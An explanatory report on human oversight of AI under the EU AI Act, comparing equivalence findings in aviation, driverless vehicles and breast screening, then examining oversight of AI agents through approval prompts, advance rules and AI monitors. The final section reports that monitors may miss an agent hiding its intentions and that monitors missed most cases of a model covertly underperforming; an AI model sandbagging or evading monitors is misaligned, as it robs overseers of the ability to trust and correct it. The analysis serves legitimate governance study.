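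Under the AI Act, systems now count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement if they meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. There is no similar rule for human oversight.

### Can a safeguard have no person in it?

Under the AI Act, equivalence could reduce the human oversight required only through the Commission's new power to limit Article 14 where EU product law protects people at least as well. Either Parliament or the Council can block such a decision. The power covers only AI in certain regulated products, so the water vendor can't rely on it.

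The draft European standard may include more detail on what should happen when nobody can intervene in time. Regulators of aircraft and road vehicles already accept some alternative safety measures after formally finding them equivalent. Some developers propose having one AI system supervise another, though that would not satisfy Article 14 on its own.

California comes closest to accepting a safeguard that involves no person. An employer doesn't have to offer job applicants an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses hiring software solely to assess their ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An accurate tool might well reject fewer good applicants than a tired recruiter would, but an applicant it rejects by mistake has no right under this regulation to have a person reconsider.

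## How do safety regulators test a claim of equivalence?

Nobody has yet had to apply the "at least equivalent" test in Article 41 of the AI Act, but aviation and road safety regulators have ruled on similar claims for decades. Some of these claims involve removing a person or a control that a person would use, such as when a car maker wants to leave out the brake pedal or an airline wants one pilot in the cockpit for part of a flight. In medicine, a large trial has tested whether software can take over much of a second radiologist's work.

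### Aircraft that don't follow the letter of a rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that breaks one of the agency's design rules. Under section 21.21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer must compensate for the breach with "factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The aircraft must also have no feature that makes it unsafe for its category.

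Suppose a rule required a lever that lets the pilot cut off fuel to a burning engine, and a manufacturer wanted software to close the fuel valve instead. The manufacturer would have to show that the software closes the valve at least as dependably as a pilot would, including when the fire has damaged a sensor.

The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) describes how officials handle such a request. The local certification office records the discussion with the manufacturer, then drafts a memorandum on the finding. A separate directorate must approve it before the FAA issues the certificate. In the memorandum, the FAA explains to the public why it considers the design equivalent and lists the features that must stay in place for the finding to hold. If the argument for the fuel valve depended on a second, independent sensor, an airline presumably couldn't remove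 that sensor later.

The FAA compares the design with the level of safety the rule was meant to achieve. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to copy the lever, but it can't choose an unusually bad lever for the comparison.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can make a similar finding when a design departs from its certification specifications. It also has a procedure for smaller departures from its "acceptable means of compliance", which are non-binding methods for meeting a binding rule. An airline that prefers its own method can propose an "alternative means of compliance". It must describe the method in full, show that it still meets the rule, and get the aviation authority's approval before using it. The vendor of a hiring tool has a much easier task under the AI Act, because it can depart from a standard and judge for itself whether the result complies.

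In November 2025 EASA proposed specifications and acceptable means of compliance for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems. If EASA adopts them, a manufacturer might propose its own way to test whether pilots understand an AI's advice, but the proposal contains no method for showing that an AI can replace the pilot. As of early December 2026, EASA does not appear to have adopted it.

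### What the second pilot does

Some manufacturers wanted one pilot to fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. EASA commissioned a study of this proposal and published the results in June 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate a level of safety equivalent to that of two pilots at the controls.

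The autopilot already flies the aircraft for most of the cruise, so the second pilot's manual flying is not hard to replace. But a second pilot also checks the first one's actions, shares the work when equipment fails, and notices if the first pilot has fallen ill or asleep. A resting pilot can't do any of this, and needs time after waking to think clearly. A manufacturer that compared only how accurately one pilot and two pilots hold a course would miss the second pilot's most important functions.

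### A robotaxi without a brake pedal

Zoox, owned by Amazon, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, inspected two and reported several apparent breaches of federal standards in December 2024, according to its investigation summary. Zoox then applied for exemptions. It first got permission to run a free demonstration service, and on 30 July 2026 it became the first company to receive a commercial exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual driving controls.

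The commercial exemption comes under Part 555 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The law offers four grounds for an exemption, and Zoox relied on the one closest to equivalence. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox had to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. The exemption also had to be in the public interest and consistent with the aims of US vehicle safety law. NHTSA published the application, asked Zoox for more information and received 120 public comments.

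The exemption covers parts of eight standards and runs until 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years.

NHTSA compared Zoox's robotaxi with conventional cars, but did not compare its software with human drivers. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that the agency noted that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces a human driver. The agency added that in an exemption decision it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance". It could therefore examine whether the robotaxi stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. But a pedal also lets a person decide when to brake, and a stopping-distance test can't show whether the software makes that decision as well as a person would.

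NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, acknowledged this gap. According to Carrier Management (2026), he said that the vehicle's systems exceed what a compliant vehicle must achieve, but that the agency still wants to be sure the software drives properly. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there is no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles are safe.

NHTSA deals with the missing driver mainly by attaching conditions to Zoox's permission. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must tell the agency about major software releases and report every month on events such as unexpected lane departures. NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission, and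 can order the whole fleet to stop if there is imminent danger. Such an order should be practical to carry out because Zoox owns and operates all its vehicles.

NHTSA (2025) set detailed conditions of this kind in its letter for the earlier demonstration service. A remote assistant had to be attentive at all times and ready to make each vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of operation and discussed the results with the agency. Utah took a similar staged approach to AI prescriptions. Zoox had to report a crash within one business day, and a vehicle stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes within five business days. Its monthly reports had to list every time a vehicle lost its connection to the operations centre for more than 15 seconds.

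Remote assistants at Zoox don't normally drive, and the demonstration letter allowed remote driving only for short tasks such as recovering a stranded vehicle. NHTSA similarly treated remote operators as a "fallback" in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle*, a 2020 decision about a delivery vehicle. Remote staff can still stop the vehicle but no longer make ordinary driving decisions.

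In July 2026, shortly before the exemption, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly at the scene of an emergency. Zoox found no injuries, and it kept its vehicles away from active fires until it had updated the software. Most human drivers would slow down on a street full of smoke. The fault was in the part of driving that the equivalence finding left out, and a company can discover faults like this only by watching what its vehicles do.

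NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Baker Donelson reports that a draft bill in Congress would require manufacturers of automated commercial vehicles, such as trucks, to document that a vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. It adds that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

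### Germany's technical supervisor

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, as long as a human "technical supervisor" can intervene from outside the vehicle. The supervisor takes over some of the driver's functions and must have suitable technical qualifications and training.

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the robotaxi could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle must stop safely, propose a way around the van and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. It may go ahead only after she approves. This decision gate applies only in the rare cases where the software can't continue within the traffic rules. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving at any time, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself safely.

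The law doesn't require the supervisor to watch the road continuously, so one person can supervise several vehicles. To guard against the supervisor's mistakes, the law requires the vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people. The vehicle must also stop safely by itself if it loses its connection to the supervisor.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 in Great Britain sets a standard for safety outcomes. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for the roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The government plans to bring the main rules into force in the second half of 2027. Regulators will be able to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation.

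A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers cause ten injuries over some distance, careful and competent drivers cause six, and an automated vehicle causes eight. Replacing average drivers with these vehicles would prevent two injuries, but the vehicles would still not meet the careful and competent standard. One can reasonably object that the stricter standard delays a technology that would save lives, but it stops a manufacturer from getting an easier test because other people drive drunk, much as a benefits agency shouldn't get an easier test because it gives its reviewers too little time.

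Accident databases don't identify careful and competent drivers, so regulators need to model them. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a model of how such a driver responds to dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. If the modelled driver could avoid a collision, the automated system should avoid it too. This kind of model works well for braking, but it would be much harder to model how a driver responds to a cyclist who looks as if she might turn.

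### The second reader of a mammogram

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram independently, and the second can catch a cancer that the first misses. The Swedish MASAI trial, described earlier, tested whether AI could take over most of the second reader's work.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women at four screening sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the standard group.

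The number of cancers found at screening can't show whether the new method is as safe, because any extra cancers it finds could include harmless ones. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Some of these grow quickly after the screening, and others are cancers the readers missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
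|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method only if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in the rate of interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed. An 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women screened.

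This is far better evidence than Zoox had to produce, because the trial compared how often the old and new arrangements failed at the same job. However, the trial used only one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Most of the radiologists were also experienced, so a clinic with newly qualified staff could get worse results.

### How a non-inferiority test works

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most a set margin worse than the old one. Such a trial starts from the assumption that the new method is worse by at least that margin, and a company needs enough data to reject that assumption. In an ordinary trial, which looks for a difference, a company could "pass" by testing too few cases to detect one.

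Suppose a human check misses 5% of errors, and a regulator would accept a replacement that misses up to one percentage point more. The test should have no more than a 5% chance of passing a replacement that is a full point worse. It should also have an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the human check. The number of errors needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 5,900.

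The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The term 0.05 × 0.95 measures how much a 5% miss rate varies by chance, the 2 accounts for variation in both groups, and 0.01 is the margin. Because the margin is squared, halving it to half a percentage point would quadruple the number needed to about 23,500. Medical trials usually allow only a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing, as MASAI effectively did, which would raise the number needed to about 7,500.

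If the human check misses 295 of its 5,900 errors, the replacement might do as follows:

| Errors the replacement misses | Difference in percentage points | Upper limit of the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295 | 0 | 0.66 | Passes |
| 310 | 0.25 | 0.92 | Passes |
| 325 | 0.51 | 1.18 | Fails |

In the last row, the observed difference is well inside the margin, but the replacement fails because the true difference could plausibly be larger than one point. The company hasn't shown that the replacement is good enough, but the regulator can't conclude from this that it is too weak.

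If 2% of a lender's decisions are wrong, it would need about 295,000 decisions in each group to collect the 5,900 errors, and someone would have to establish which decisions were wrong. Giving both checks the same cases can save a lot of work. If the checks disagreed on 4% of the errors, about 2,500 errors in total would be enough. Using the same cases works for loan applications, which a person and a program can both read, but not for driving, where only one of them can control the car.

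Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. If a system makes 100,000 errors a year, a margin of one percentage point allows 1,000 more of them to get through. The regulator should set the margin before the test, because a company that already knows its results could choose a margin that fits them.

Standards can also slip over a series of tests. A replacement that is actually half a point worse has about a one in three chance of passing the test above. If the company then compared each new program with the one before it, every program could pass while the miss rate kept rising. To prevent this, each new version should have to match the original human check.

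### The steps these decisions share

Laws and methods differ between these fields, but a complete test of equivalence has much the same steps in all of them.

| Step | Zoox exemption | Breast screening trial |
|---|---|---|
| Name what the old component did | Let a driver brake and see behind her | Caught cancers the first reader missed |
| Show how the new one does it | Software controls the brakes, with remote assistants as a fallback | AI scores and marks images; two people read the riskiest |
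| Compare failures | Vehicle compared with one that complies; software not compared with a driver | Interval cancers in two randomly assigned groups |
| Set conditions | Limits on weather, passengers and fleet size | A radiologist reads every image |
| Monitor | Monthly and incident reports | Follow-up to the next screening round |
| Revoke if necessary | NHTSA can suspend or end permission | A clinic could return to double reading |

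The first step, listing a component's functions, is the easiest to get wrong. People tend to describe a component by its most visible job, such as flying the plane for a second pilot or stopping the car for a brake pedal. A company won't test for a function it leaves off the list, so its results may look excellent even if the replacement doesn't perform that function.

The later steps can partly make up for a weak comparison. NHTSA couldn't compare the robotaxi's software with a driver, so it limited the number of vehicles and kept the power to stop them. That is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty as long as the first failures are small and someone reports them. But these conditions aren't evidence that the software is equivalent to a driver, and stopping the vehicles after a crash doesn't help anyone already injured in it.

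Returning to the old arrangement also gets harder with time. A hospital that has relied on AI for ten years may no longer employ enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. A regulator could require the hospital to keep some radiologists in practice, but this would reduce the saving.

### Disasters too rare to count

Rare failures are hard to compare because there are few to count. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. If each of Zoox's 105 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, this would take about 52 years. The 5,000 vehicles that the exemption allows could do it in 13 months, but they would expose the public to the risk before the test had measured it.

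Failures that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to demonstrate by flying. Aviation engineers partly solve this problem by calculating the risk from the failure rates of individual components. If two independent devices each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a human supervisor and an automatic switch rely on the same faulty sensor, they can fail together, and multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates the risk. Software failure rates are also hard to estimate, because software doesn't wear out at a known rate like a pump. It fails in situations its designers didn't expect, as Zoox's might have done in heavy smoke. Aviation regulators therefore examine how a company develops and checks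 its software instead of assigning it a failure rate. Learned systems are harder to examine this way because nobody wrote the rules they follow.

### When conditions change

A test result applies only to the version of the system and the conditions that the company tested. A fraud tool might match caseworkers on last year's benefit claims and then do much worse in a recession, when many more people lose their jobs mid-month and have irregular income records. Caseworkers would find these claims difficult too, but they could read a letter from the employer.

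NHTSA's approach is to update the operating conditions as the vehicles and their software change. A regulator could also give every finding of equivalence an expiry date and require a new comparison after a major update. This would take a lot of testing if the company released software every two weeks and each comparison needed thousands of errors. In practice, the regulator would have to accept smaller tests for minor updates and some risk of mistaking a major update for a minor one.

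### Values without an error rate

Equivalence testing works well for mammograms and brakes because almost everyone agrees on what counts as failure. If the car stops, hardly any passenger feels wronged that software pressed the brakes instead of a person.

A decision to end someone's disability pension is different because the claimant may want an official to hear her out, even if software would reach the right answer more often. No experiment can show how much extra accuracy would make up for losing that conversation, so any non-inferiority margin for dignity would be arbitrary.

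Legislators have to decide this kind of question, and some already have. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when the effects on a person are serious, and a department can't avoid that requirement by showing that its software makes fewer mistakes.

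## Can AI agents be overseen without case-by-case human approval?

Most of the systems discussed so far produce one result at a time, such as a ranking, a credit score or a prescription. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. EU law does not formally define an agent, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), but the EDPS and the European Commission describe agents as systems that work across several tools with little human involvement in the intermediate steps.

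Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its ranking tool with an agent and tells it to fill 40 store manager jobs. The agent places advertisements, answers candidates' questions, ranks applications, books interviews and sends rejections. If it takes 5,000 actions a day and a recruiter spends 20 seconds approving each one, approval takes almost 28 hours of work a day. The chain could stop approving each action, but recruitment is a high-risk use, so from 2 December 2027 people must still be able to oversee the agent effectively.

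### Why agents strain Article 14

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the overseer's powers in Article 14(4) depend on a form of control that is hard to establish for agents. A person must be able to follow the system's behaviour in real time, and someone must be able to halt or reverse its actions. But agents act faster than people can read and may hand parts of a task to other agents. People also have a limited understanding of how agents reach their decisions.

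Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollbacks will always work. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events is useful only if someone has foreseen those events, and an agent may meet situations that nobody planned for. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, needs a safe state to return to, and some actions are irreversible.

The objection to kill switches applies less to a button that a person presses, because the recruiter can stop the hiring agent for any reason, including one nobody foresaw. It is hard for her to know when to press it, though, since the reason may be somewhere in a log of 5,000 entries. The point about rollback is stronger, because the chain can't get back a good candidate who was rejected on Monday and took another job on Wednesday.

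An ordinary ranking tool can cause that harm too, but an agent is harder to correct because its later steps build on earlier ones. If it wrongly sets a degree as a requirement for store managers, it will put the requirement in the advertisement, rank applicants by it and reject those without a degree. A recruiter who overrides one rejection leaves the other errors in place.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but doesn't require deployers to implement them. That seems too strong, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. They are more convincing when they argue that this general duty doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. The vendor may also know too little to explain the agent's behaviour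 to a recruiter, because it will often build the agent on another company's model and the Act may not entitle it to enough information about that model.

### Which agents does Article 14 cover?

Many agents fall outside Article 14 because they aren't high-risk. For example, an agent that writes code for a shop's website usually isn't. But the European Commission would treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

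The draft guidelines could also cover agents not designed for recruitment. Suppose a company sells a general office agent as suitable for almost any task. The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the agent's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable, unless the company's materials consistently limit the agent's use or exclude high-risk uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring both providers and deployers of general-purpose agents under the high-risk rules.

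The draft covers only classification, so it doesn't explain how to oversee an agent. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where AI is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse. The Commission doesn't have to follow their advice.

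### What people do when an agent asks permission

The most detailed figures on human approval come from companies that make coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve its actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some or all commands run without a prompt.

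Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It had 1,053 paid professional testers take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

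The testers had none of their own work to lose, so people may be more careful in their jobs. But most testers approved the command even though they knew that someone was evaluating them.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve something larger, such as a plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they find errors, since a user may reject a sound plan if she prefers another approach.

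In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users had largely moved from approving Claude Code's actions beforehand to monitoring it and stepping in. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Not every interruption was a correction, since in 17% of cases the user stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

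Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits from that conclusion. Its evidence on experienced users comes overwhelmingly from software engineering, where people can test code before they release it, while a recruiter has no comparable way to test a decision to reject an applicant.

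### Fewer approvals and firmer limits

Singapore has written the most detailed government guidance on this problem. The government published its framework for agents on 22 January 2026 and described it as the first in the world to give companies comprehensive guidance on deploying them (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

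Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) considers continuous human oversight of every agent impractical at scale. The current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users may also set their own thresholds, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

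Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic estimated in February that they made up only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface. At that rate, the hiring agent would need approval 40 times a day, and a recruiter spending three minutes on each request would need two hours. But Anthropic counted an email to a customer as irreversible, and nearly half the actions in its sample were software engineering. An agent that writes to candidates all day would need approval far more often, unless the chain exempted routine messages such as interview reminders.

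The chain can also restrict what the agent is able to do. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and no more access than the person it acts for has. It generally prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions. If the hiring agent can't connect to the payroll database, nobody has to rely on it to follow an instruction to stay out.

Spending limits should apply to totals as well as single purchases. Otherwise, an agent that may spend €100 on an advertisement without approval can spend €50,000 by placing 500 of them. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, lets an agent run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets the maximum total transfer and specifies which employee records the agent may access. The system then blocks and logs any action outside those limits.

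Another company in the framework, Dayos, sets its support agent's autonomy according to how serious a mistake would be and whether staff could reverse it:

| Share of tickets | Example | What the agent does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | Resolves the request with the user | Audit a cross-section biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connection between systems | Finds the likely cause and proposes a fix | Approve the fix before it runs |
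| 10% | Security change | Nothing | Do the work themselves |

Logs and samples are most useful for detecting harm that no single action reveals. If the hiring agent offers every candidate an interview at 8 a.m., each booking looks harmless, but parents of young children may keep dropping out. A recruiter who approves bookings one at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern. Someone who compares a month's bookings with the dropouts might, but too late to help that month's candidates.

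IMDA also recommends auditing the human reviewers, since very few overrides or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. If a supervisor is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. The hiring agent would hold a rejection until Monday if nobody was available over the weekend.

X0PA, a recruitment software company described in the framework, has humans approve shortlisting and final selection. The supermarket chain may need similar checkpoints regardless of what Article 14 allows, because an agent that rejects applicants on its own makes solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

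### Can people oversee an agent before it runs?

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that overseers do much of their work before and after each task. In the supermarket example, the head of recruitment would write a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's rules, limits and values, and when it must stop and ask. She might forbid the agent to reject candidates for lacking a degree, and require it to consult her whenever a candidate mentions a disability. After each task she would read the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, then revise the agenda.

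Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is compatible with Article 14. A well-designed agent would let her inspect what it did, express her instructions as reasons it can act on, and change them later. They match these properties, together with automatic triggers that call in a person, to the powers in Article 14(4). The article's wording supports some of this better than the rest:

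| Wording of Article 14 | What advance rules and later inspection provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight "during the period in which they are in use" | She revises the rules between tasks, while the chain is using the agent | Nothing, if "use" means the whole deployment; the task itself, if it means a single run |
| "duly monitor its operation" | Logs, and alerts for problems she foresaw | Other problems, until someone reads the logs |
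| Override or reverse output "in any particular situation" | General rules that prevent some bad results | Her judgment about one candidate before a rejection goes out |
| "intervene in the operation" or interrupt it | An agent that stops when it meets a set condition | A person's power to stop it for an unforeseen reason |

An arrangement with only advance rules and later inspection would therefore probably fail, at least for an agent that can reject people. Baum and colleagues want advance oversight to complement, rather than replace, intervention while the agent is running, and their case for compliance depends on keeping the override and stop functions. Their more persuasive point is that live intervention alone is too weak. If effective oversight of an agent also requires good advance rules, Article 14 would oblige the vendor to build an agent that can follow them.

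Their comparison omits awareness of automation bias, one item on the article's list. An overseer who reads an agent's justifications may accept one that is well written but wrong. IMDA warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the head of recruitment should also look at the applications.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could create an illusion of control. A company could write a detailed agenda and file an inspection report every month without changing how the agent behaves. They also limit their analysis to one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't cover supervision by an institution or by several people sharing the role, which is how a supermarket chain would probably organise the work.

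It is also unclear how writing the agenda affects the chain's legal position. Baum and colleagues treat writing the agenda mainly as the deployer's job under Article 26. But if an agenda changed the agent enough to count as a "substantial modification", the chain could become the provider and take on the Article 14 duties.

### Can an AI monitor stand in for the person?

Some developers now let a second AI system approve or block an agent's actions. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main subscription plans in August 2026. OpenAI had released a similar option for its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of this option with 10,000 actions. The agent takes 9,280 of them inside a restricted environment, where it needs no approval.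 The second system approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. In four of those seven cases the agent finds a safer way to continue, and in the other three it asks the user, who would otherwise have received 720 requests.

A monitor can't replace the human overseer of a high-risk system, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons". The vendor could build a monitor into the hiring agent to help the recruiter, but she would have to be able to oversee both the agent and the monitor. For most coding agents, Article 14 doesn't prevent a monitor from replacing human oversight.

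The main arguments for monitors are speed and coverage. A monitor can check every request before it takes effect, at any hour, without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate monitor has a simpler job than the agent. The agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while the monitor only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

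The comparison in Anthropic's experiment is biased towards the monitor, because the people in it were answering one prompt after another instead of concentrating on a few important decisions. Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

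The published totals from the experiment also show how far people and the monitor made the same mistakes:

| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked, but only about 5% (six commands) of those it allowed. Six is a small number, but the pattern suggests that some dangerous commands are hard for both testers and the monitor to detect. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A check by a tired person therefore adds very little to a monitor.

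An agent and its monitor may share blind spots, especially if they use the same underlying model. For example, if both treat a gap in a CV as a sign that an applicant is unreliable, the monitor will approve rejections it should question.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that their monitor doesn't guarantee security or defend against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors missed most cases in which a model quietly did worse work.

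People can look for some of these failures only if they see more than the monitor's refusals. In OpenAI's illustration, the user hears about three of the 720 requests and learns nothing about any mistakes among the 713 approvals. To find such mistakes, someone would have to read a sample of the approved requests, preferably before seeing the monitor's verdict. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

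Like the program that rechecked benefit flags in an earlier example, a monitor can't be held answerable for the outcome. Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets an agent's rules answerable for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she was not at fault. They mean that she has a moral duty to account for what happened, which doesn't settle who pays compensation. The chain could give the head of recruitment that role, but she would also need the authority to change the rules, replace the monitor and switch off the agent, so that she could prevent harm rather than mostly take the blame for it.
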